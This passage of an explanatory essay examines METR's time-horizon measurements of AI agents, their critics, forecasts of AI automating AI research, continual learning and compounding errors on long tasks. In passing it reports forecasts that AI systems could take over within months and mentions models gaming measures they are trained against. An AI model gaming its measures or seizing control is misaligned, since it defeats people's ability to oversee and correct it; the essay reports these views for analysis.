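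If METR overstated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would shrink together and the doubling time would stay the same. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, which would set the forecast dates back by about a year at the latest rate, or just under two years at the older seven-month rate. In a METR note on the measure's limitations (2026), Thomas Kwa adds that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grew with length would change the doubling time little. But he concedes his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that METR could be systematically misjudging the longest tasks, most of which have no human timing, in which case some of the acceleration in 2025 might not be real. The seven-month trend is therefore better supported than the recent, faster one, which the forecasts with the earliest dates rely on.

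Models may also have seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task families that Witkin could trace, 11 had public solutions and another ten were public without solutions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 just 14 tasks covered one to four hours, the range that the leading models had then reached. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained its models on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. Kwa accepts that there is a general problem, because any task that a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. To stay ahead of the AI companies, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than they do. But growth continued when METR added new and much longer tasks, and memorized answers alone would not easily explain that.

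Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects to the 50% success threshold because few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. Kwa partly agrees, saying that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean people can safely delegate 12-hour tasks and that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the need for human help, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

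The 50% bar matters less for the comparison with people. In the two groups of longer tasks in the 2025 paper, METR's skilled professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%, though Kwa says that many failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Doctoral students do only slightly better, with 57% finishing within ten years. A stricter bar also seems to delay the result but not change its direction. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled just as fast, every 204 days. However, Kwa points out that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit its upper and lower parts separately, and the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks.

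The satirical post *METR Time Horizon 2.0* makes a related point about how much a time horizon depends on who picks the tasks. It applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel, using 23 tasks that the post's author chose, and gets an 80% horizon of 6.5 hours and a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks. The 50% horizon is more than 300 times the 80% horizon, so the curve is nearly flat, and how long a task takes a person has very little to do with whether Excel can do it. The curves for language models fall much more steeply, so task length does help predict whether they will succeed.

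Witkin's most serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. They don't involve other people, the surroundings rarely change, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. METR scored its own tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and in the messier half no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

Kwa and colleagues reply that success on the messier half was lower but rose at a similar rate, with no sign of leveling off. METR later found a similar pattern across subjects. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. On tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a mouse, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but still growing exponentially. If the growth rates are alike, that gap is five to seven doublings, or three to four years at the old rate, so a model's weak subjects would be a few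 years behind its strong ones rather than permanently out of reach. This is probably the best argument that the gap is closing, but even the messier tasks have to be ones a program can score. When researchers inside AI companies give agents real work, success is much lower but also rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an increase from 23% to 46% between March and October on tasks of two to four hours.

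A reader who replied to Witkin at Transformer said that the graph clearly contains some signal, and that critics should write down how far they expect it to fail elsewhere. For instance, a critic who thinks shopkeeping is different could predict which mistakes an agent will still make in a shop in 2028.

### From a working week to a working year

The curve also gives predictions for tasks that nobody has tested. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like Opus 4.6, and suppose that its 80% horizon is an hour and a half. The odds of success fall from four to one at 1.5 hours to even at 12 hours. So each eightfold increase in length divides the odds by four, which makes β equal to two thirds. The rest follows from the formula:

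| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 31% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 15% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 3% |

The predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It drops from 50% on the 12-hour task to 3% on a task that takes a working year, which is 167 times as long. The 3% is a guess from extending the curve, since METR fitted such curves to tasks that mostly take less than a day.

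As the horizon grows, the whole curve then moves toward longer tasks. To go from 40 hours to 2,000, the horizon must grow 50-fold, or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 20 months from November 2026, until the summer of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it takes until early 2030. Reaching an 80% success rate on year-long tasks, with the same β, takes three more doublings, which at the faster rate means mid-2029. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. On the latest trend, it would come around mid-2027.

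These dates are based on growth continuing at the rate of the last few years, which depends on AI companies finding more computing power, money and training tasks. They are also based on the step from one-month to two-month tasks being no harder for developers than the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks was. That can't be tested with the existing data, because almost all of it comes from tasks shorter than a week.

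It isn't clear what a very long horizon would mean. Kwa calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Most projects of that length involve other people, and METR's tasks in January 2026 involved nobody else. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might manage the whole job alone. METR had no tasks that could show which. The difference would have been large for Wiles, who relied heavily on colleagues.

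The extrapolation could also be too slow. A machine that could do any task a person can do, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling would never reach infinity, so each doubling would have to come faster than the last. This reasoning is sound if machines do reach that point, but it doesn't establish when they would. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, includes such a speed-up in its model. Kwa notes that changing the one number that controls the speed-up moves the model's forecast for a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

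### Speed and copies in place of persistence

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, argues that AI systems may not need to be able to work on a single task for years in order to do years of work. Her argument is based on how people divide up their work. People can't usefully split an hour of work on one bug, because each step depends on the result of the last. Two people could share a day's work on a small browser game, but they would keep getting in each other's way. A month's work divides quite well, and a project of several years nearly always goes to a team. Much of what people call a year-long software task may therefore consist of tasks that take a few weeks each.

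If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going. Some would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep careful records, so that none had to hold the entire project in its context window. People rarely document their work that thoroughly because it is tedious and expensive, while agents are cheap and don't get bored. Cotra doubts that this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project into clean pieces might itself take two months, and people on a team benefit from a sense of the whole project that they can't get from a list of tickets. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team instead of one person, which would make many giant projects only moderately hard.

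Agents already work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, which adds to the effect. An agent working nonstop at five times human speed would finish a person's 2,000-hour working year in 17 days.

Copies also allow more attempts. An agent with a 31% chance at a 40-hour task would have about a 98% chance of at least one success in ten tries, if the tries were independent and something could pick out the one that worked. But GPT-5 failed every time at a third of the tasks near its horizon, so extra attempts could raise its success there from about a half to two thirds at most. And without a good test, a business owner who got ten plans from ten tries would still have to work out which one to use.

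Where a good test exists, though, making many attempts can achieve much of what people achieve through persistence. If a thousand mathematicians each work for seven years on a problem that one of them solves, the other 999 lose those years of their careers. A company that runs a thousand copies of a model can use a proof checker to identify a correct proof, and it loses only the cost of computing on the failed attempts. That cost is not trivial. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR's early work on the "expenditure horizon" suggests that people become the cheaper option as budgets grow.

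Cotra allows that a mathematician who struggles with one hard conjecture for a year may be doing a true year-long task. Wiles's repair of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which combined two failed methods, is a good example. A thousand agents could well have tried both methods in a week, but one of them would still have had to see that each method supplied what the other lacked.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

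The newest argument is that progress may be accelerating because AI systems now do part of the research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the fall of 2026 to investigate this. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models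 are included.

If research sped up and time horizons grew faster in proportion, all the dates above would come sooner. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, they would reach 2,000 hours in 10 months instead of 20.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, a good part of it will last only as long as spending keeps growing that fast. The report also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, so the doubled pace may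 not extend to choosing what to research.

### The forecasts

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it has been to keep up. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The next month, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. She decided that her forecast had been much too low and guessed that the true figure by December would be over 100 hours, which she expected would be hard to measure. METR's November estimate of about a working week is at the top of her January range and well short of her second guess. She kept her estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026 at 10%, because that also takes research judgment and creativity, at which AI systems still seemed worse than people. She thought it much more likely within three to five years.

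The AI Futures Project has instead predicted progress that was too fast. Naam recounts that in the fast scenario of its 2025 forecast, AI would be doing METR-style software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. The measured horizon was about a week. After METR's report on Anthropic, the project nevertheless moved its forecast dates earlier. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, now seemed set for 2027 after all. The project thinks AI will probably be able to automate AI research completely in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance slightly below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expects very rapid progress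 even sooner and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the shortest of these forecasts outliers even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years. It also describes how small this community is, noting for example that Cotra and Christiano are married. Several of the forecasters rely on the same time-horizon series and the same redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Cotra has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

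## The case that the gap will last

Most critics of these forecasts accept that AI systems can do longer and longer software tasks. But they doubt that this trend will lead to systems that can run a business or a research program, because they think people bring something to such work that current training doesn't supply. Some say it is the ability to learn on the job or experience of how long-running projects turn out, while others say it is evolved instincts or the judgment to choose a worthwhile aim.

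Critics also differ in what they mean by lasting. Some mean that the gap will last for some years because nobody has yet found the method or gathered the data to close it, while others mean that no method or data ever could. Herbert Simon's view that AI needs no new kind of mechanism rules out only a gap that can never be closed, not one that lasts twenty years. Someone deciding in 2026 whether to train as a biologist would want to know which a critic means.

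### Learning on the job

Unlike people, language models mostly don't get better at a job by doing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, based a popular argument on this difference in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do any mental work a person can.) Patel had spent over a hundred hours making small tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, text-only tasks that models should do well.

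He thought the bigger problem was that the rating stayed the same. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and adjusting their work. A model's suggestions also improved within a session after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had picked up when the session ended. He could write instructions for the next session, but he compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next beginner a page of notes. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he added that even if an endless line of students each left notes for the next, none would ever play well at the first attempt.

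If notes can't convey a skill, the handicap grows with the length of the job. A new employee can fix a bug without knowing much about the company, but by the second year much of that person's value comes from what they learned in the first. Patel gives an example in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told an AI researcher that her work had included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that nobody would build a training program around the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for next week's small task. People learn such tasks throughout the workday without a special training program.

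Patel also treats the AI companies' spending as evidence. They pay to train their AI models specifically to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, which he argues would be pointless if the models could soon learn such skills at work. This evidence is rather weak, as he partly concedes. Even if models learned quickly, teaching a common tool once, before release, would be cheaper than having every copy learn it again.

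People at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it looked. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues more modestly that a long context window and good stored notes can replace changes to a model's weights for most practical purposes. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context.

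Patel answers this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). In Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, each token in the context uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory, so a record of ten million tokens would need 3.2 terabytes. In training, the same model stored less than a tenth of a bit per token, about 35 million times less. Newer designs need less memory for context, and Patel doesn't think model design is the main obstacle. But he thinks people learn well partly because they compress what they take in, keeping the intuition and forgetting the exact record.

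One way to do the same with a model is "on-policy self-distillation". A model does a week of real work and finishes with the record of that week in its context. The developer then has the same model attempt the work without the record, and adjusts its weights so that its token-by-token predictions move closer to those of the version with the record. Nobody has to grade the week's work. But the method can pass on only what the model learned during the week, and the training has to add it without erasing older skills, a common failure called catastrophic forgetting.

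Patel has changed his mind about how long the weakness will last. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and found it very implausible that automated researchers could discover the missing method while lacking a child's ability to learn. By November 13, 2026, he expected such researchers to do something close to that. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicts AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

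Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel stood by the original observation, saying that GPT-6 could solve the most famous problems in mathematics but still couldn't be his video editor. So Douglas's prediction for 2026 had not come true by then, at least for the job Patel cares about. Patel's example also suggests a test. Someone could hire a human editor and an AI editor on the same day, give both the same ordinary feedback and no custom training, and compare them after six months. If the AI knew the channel and its audience as well as the person did, the argument would fail.

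### Few outcomes from long projects

A model that doesn't learn at work has to get its skills from training, and reinforcement learning needs finished attempts to score. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model nonstop for a year, which has 8,760 hours. If it takes T hours for an attempt to produce an outcome, the developer gets 1,000 × 8,760 / T outcomes in the year:

| Time until the outcome | Outcomes in a year | Rounds of training in a year |
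|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8,760,000 | 8,760 |
| One day | 365,000 | 365 |
| One week | About 52,000 | 52 |
| One month | 12,000 | 12 |
| One year | 1,000 | 1 |

In each round of training, every copy of the model makes one attempt, and the developer then adjusts the weights. Adding copies produces more outcomes but no more rounds. With a million copies, a developer could collect a million year-long attempts, but would have to wait a year to learn anything from how they ended, and by then would probably have replaced the model that made them. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale. Patel noted in 2025 that a model doing office work on a screen may need to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the task correctly.

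Speed solves part of this problem. At five times human speed, 1,000 agents running nonstop could finish about 22,000 programming projects of 2,000 hours each in a year. But running a shop through all its seasons would still take a year, however fast the agents worked.

People see far fewer outcomes than this. A shopkeeper who works for 40 years sees 40 Christmases, and a biologist might choose four or five research programs in a career. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a model learns much less than a person from each outcome. Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as efficiently as people during training. If that figure held for long projects, a model would learn from a thousand outcomes what a person learns from a thousandth of one. But this is a very rough figure for training in general, and the true ratio for long projects could be quite different.

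Developers make up for the inefficiency with repetition. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of some software, have them all try to add the same feature, and see which attempts worked. Patel calls a task "grindable" if agents can repeat it this way, and he thinks this matters as much as whether a program can check the result. The need for repetition would help explain why AI systems have been slow to master websites and office software. A program can easily check whether an order went through, but a thousand agents can't practice the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon will detect and block them.

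Developers can build imitation websites instead, and Patel expects AI systems to become good at building them. He sees no similar workaround for an election campaign, a court case or a new company. Each takes months or years in the real world, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to find out whether that decision mattered.

AI companies are betting that a model that has learned from millions of short tasks to plan, notice its errors and try something else will do the same on long ones. METR's measurements show this happening in software, on tasks that take people up to about a week. Patel calls the wider question open. Amodei has remarked that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and Patel takes this as a hint of the limits, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle. Even if that ability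 doesn't carry over to longer contexts, a habit of checking one's work might still carry over from a day's work to a month's.

Developers can also grade the steps along the way. A shop's weekly accounts provide 52 signals a year instead of one. This works well when a step is plainly progress, such as proving a statement that the final theorem needs. It works less well for a price cut that raises sales now and lowers them later. To grade that week correctly, the grader would have to know how the year turns out, or already have the judgment that the training is supposed to produce.

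Another possibility is that a model could build its own simulation of the job and practice in it, which Patel calls "dreaming". He points to EfficientZero, a game-playing program that rehearses dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person who had played for as long. But a shop's customers are much harder to simulate than an Atari game. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the difficulty is general. Their "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital summarizes in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world while it works.

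Paying customers might be a better source. If 100,000 shops used the same agent for a year, the developer would have 100,000 real outcomes without running any practice shops. Patel thinks AI companies are wasting their most valuable data by not training on what happens in use. He imagines that by late 2027 a model might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and keep what it learned. Each shop's results would still take a year to arrive, but the developer would have far more of them than any shopkeeper ever sees.

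The argument would be wrong if a model trained only on tasks of a day or less could run a business for a year as well as competent people with the same money in the same market. It would gain support if models kept improving at every task developers can repeat but stalled at lawsuits and election campaigns.

### Instincts for long-term goals

Some participants in online discussions of AI trace the difference back to evolution. Over many generations, people who could pursue distant goals, such as getting a family through the winter, left more descendants. On this view, people are born with drives and a rough instinct for long-term effort, which all their later learning builds on, and a language model starts without them. Developers usually make up for missing instincts with data, which is how models learn grammar, but there is no comparable supply of data on long-term effort. Published text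 mostly contains the results of long projects, and records of the daily decisions behind them, such as Darwin's notebooks, are rare. Training on short tasks adds little, so a model ends up with only a limited sense of long-term purpose.

Someone who had taught philosophy to college students disagreed. The students had written only three-paragraph essays before, and they struggled with long papers that required serious reading. People who carry out research projects well have usually done several of similar length before. If so, people have no special instinct for long projects, only a general ability to learn things well from a few examples. Many doctoral students never finish, which fits this view, since they have the same inherited drives as everyone else. Some of those drives may also do harm, such as the escalation of commitment that Staw found.

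But some people finish their first long project. Wiles had never spent seven years on one problem before he started on Fermat's Last Theorem. People can learn from a project while they work on it, and a defender of the evolutionary view argued that models can't yet do this because they need too many examples. The two sides then nearly agreed that people stand out mainly for learning quickly from little experience. This is close to Patel's point about learning on the job, but adds evolution as an explanation of where the ability came from.

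People and agents may also differ in motivation. Wiles went back to his broken proof without being told to, whereas an agent keeps working because its instructions and scaffold make it. It isn't clear how much this matters, because an agent's owner can restart it as often as necessary at very little cost.

If a model became good at projects of several months after completing three or four of them, about as many as a young scientist might, the head start from evolution would hardly matter. Even if it does matter now, it wouldn't make the gap permanent. Evolution produced those drives through long trial and selection, and developers could try to produce something similar by training, if they could run enough long attempts.

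### Deciding what is worth doing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", one as important as electricity that will spread about as slowly. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture Narayanan, a Princeton professor, gave to AI researchers in Seoul in July 2026, divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that the engineers understand well enough to answer for. Coding agents shrink only the building, which he estimates was about a third of the work. If that third took no time, the whole job would go one and a half times as fast.

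Narayanan argues that AI improves fastest where results are easy to check, and that nobody can easily check whether something was worth building. He therefore expects people to move from doing the work to directing it. He makes the same argument about human creativity, which people don't understand well enough to have a clear test that developers could train a model against. He also suggests that people improve their mental picture of a problem while working on it, so they can sleep on it and come back better able to solve it. Today's systems can't do this, and most research on continual learning aims instead to prevent models from forgetting what they already know. He offers these ideas as hypotheses that still need testing.

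Other writers see a similar limit. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence so far that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. Lambert writes that this will make experiments much easier without making the models very different in nature, and that good ideas may become more valuable than good execution. Mowshowitz notes that much of the AI Futures Project's analysis also treats "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are promising, as the main thing AI research still needs people for. The project's forecasters, however, expect AI systems to acquire it soon.

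Patel replies to Ord that AI has solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without being able to ask powerful questions. He thinks this ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new theory may be worth more to them than a hundred proofs. An AI company mainly wants its models to be smarter and cheaper to train, so it gains from any change that achieves this, even if no one can explain why it works.

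The AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that someone has to choose a measure before a machine can improve it. In her view, turning vague aims into measures that a model can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered with measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text written by 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that past inventions have proved useful well beyond the measure they were built to improve. For example, researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve translation.

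This is a good answer for AI research, where the first of those measures has guided progress for years. It is much less convincing for the shop or the biology laboratory, which have no such measure. For those, Patel's case requires machines first to automate AI research by improving measurable things, and that research then to produce a way to teach judgment about things nobody can measure. Developers could also train a model to predict which research plans experts will like. That would give them a quick score, but it would predict a plan's results no better than the experts can.

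Showing that a machine has good judgment could take as long as the projects it chooses. Narayanan's group is trying a faster test. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a fairly open-ended problem from a paper that researchers have written but not yet published. Those researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, then judge what the agents did. If judges like these came to prefer the agents' approaches to those of good human teams, that would seriously weaken Narayanan's argument, although people would still have chosen the problem.

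### Years, decades or for good

None of these critics clearly claims that machines will never catch up. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's episode list, Andrej Karpathy thought in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away and that the problems were difficult but "tractable". The list also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who a month later called it "a very fundamental thing" that models generalize much worse than people. But Sutskever runs a company named Safe Superintelligence, so he appears to expect that someone will fix this. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he and Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning.

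Of the forecasts that give a date, the AI researcher Ege Erdil's is the most distant. His median date for full automation is 2040, Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. The two agreed that this isn't a huge difference and that society needs a plan either way.

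Narayanan means decades, but partly for another reason. Factories took about 40 years to reorganize around electricity, and he expects companies to need about as long to reorganize around AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* likewise emphasizes the long chain of events between a more capable model and any effect on society. A model might therefore be able to run a shop competently long before many owners let it. Patel rejects this explanation of why companies have been slow to use AI. Companies hire people all the time, he says, so they would quickly take on AI systems that really worked like employees. Narayanan's side also makes a claim about ability, predicting in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) that AI systems will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

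Slow feedback on long projects will outlast any particular model, but it gives people no permanent advantage because it delays them just as much. Their control over aims is more likely to last. Narayanan opposes automating peer review because it would hand the direction of science to AI systems, and he thinks human understanding is part of the purpose of science. Both objections would still apply if models became more capable. Similarly, in Rittel and Webber's freeway example, a city would still have to decide what it wanted even if a machine could advise it better than any planner. People could keep that role however good the machines became, though they could also give it away. Narayanan accepts that keeping control may become impossible in some distant future, but he thinks it is much too early to stop trying.

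## Why longer tasks are harder for AI systems

Agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, and how long their time horizons can grow depends on the reason. If each step carries a small risk of a ruinous mistake, developers can keep extending the tasks agents can complete by making each step more reliable. But agents may also fail because a month-long task tends to have a vaguer goal than an hour-long one and to need more specialized knowledge. More careful execution would not clarify the goal or supply the knowledge.

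### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. It needs about 99.93% reliability per step, or one mistake in roughly 1,400 steps, to have a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

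Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the same equation for length. The number of steps at which the agent still succeeds with probability s is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at which the agent has an even chance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising p, an agent's success rate on each step, from 99.9% to 99.99% lets it do tasks ten times as long. The same gain adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, so progress on that test can seem to have nearly stopped. In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used similar assumptions to argue that language models of this kind are doomed because their errors compound. The two arguments use the same arithmetic but differ on whether p can keep rising.

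The weakest assumption is that the agent never repairs a mistake. A programmer who breaks something usually finds out from the tests and fixes it. Agents do this too, though how often depends heavily on the task.

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's measurements. Nobody knows how many steps a METR task has, so Ord used minutes of human working time instead and supposed that each minute carries the same risk of failure. Success then declines with length the way a radioactive sample decays over time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is

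S = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work doesn't mean being able to do two days' work. The 80% horizon follows by setting S to 0.8:

t/h = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

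When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. He considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32 for such noisy data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The constant failure rate model didn't fit people as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting a subtask that went wrong. He also suggested that METR may have averaged together people of different ability, with the strongest keeping the average up on long tasks.

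### Tasks that an agent always or never solves

Later measurements moved further from a third. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, the ratio is a quarter or less for nine of the ten leading models that Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, analyzed. (For METR's logistic curve the ratio is 4^(−1/β), where β is the steepness of the curve, so a β of two thirds gives a ratio of one eighth.)

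Differences between tasks can explain this even if the agent fails at a constant rate within each task. Suppose that at every length half of the tasks suit the agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half don't, with a half-life of 15 minutes. Over the whole set, the agent's 50% horizon is about 66 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, a ratio of one sixth. The 50% average at 66 minutes combines a success rate of about 95% on the tasks that suit the agent with one of about 5% on the others.

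GPT-5's results look rather like this, since it always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. When METR ran a system several times on the same task, all the runs ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on the task's length and luck.

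An agent that fails by bad luck should succeed on another try, so one that fails six times out of six probably can't do some part of the task. Making each step a little more reliable won't necessarily help.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve:

S = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k equal to 1, this is Ord's original model. With k below 1, the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the values for agents cluster around 0.6 and have hardly changed as models improved, while the value for people is about 0.37. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the original model gives an agent a 0.1% chance of success. A k of 0.6 gives it a 6% chance, and a person with the same 50% horizon would have a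 20% chance.

The length of task that AI systems can complete with 99% reliability is much harder to estimate. Hamilton's curve puts this length at one twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and both curves fit the existing data about equally well. Ord calls these 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", but much useful work needs that level of reliability.

Zhao proved that a mixture of tasks can produce the same success curve whether the risk of failure within each task falls, stays constant or rises. A k below 1 in a curve like METR's therefore doesn't show that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

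Repeated runs are more informative. If the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four straight successes should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that puts it at a bit more than two fifths of the ordinary horizon, so agents are more consistent on a given task than the constant-risk model predicts.

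Zhao gives two possible reasons. The risk of failure may rise as an agent gets further into a task, or a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs to do it. The evidence is fragile, because on the enlarged set of tasks the effect was no longer clear for any leading model when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. To settle the matter, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, and METR's data don't include such runs.

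### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a single, very artificial task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan, so any failure had to come from errors in carrying out the steps.

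Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the run went on, whereas people usually get better at a routine with practice.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model was given. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the record wasn't their problem. Adding wrong answers to the record lowered accuracy at turn 100, and adding more lowered it further. The researchers call this effect "self-conditioning", and larger models were just as vulnerable to it. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong answers, another wrong answer may be the likely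 continuation.

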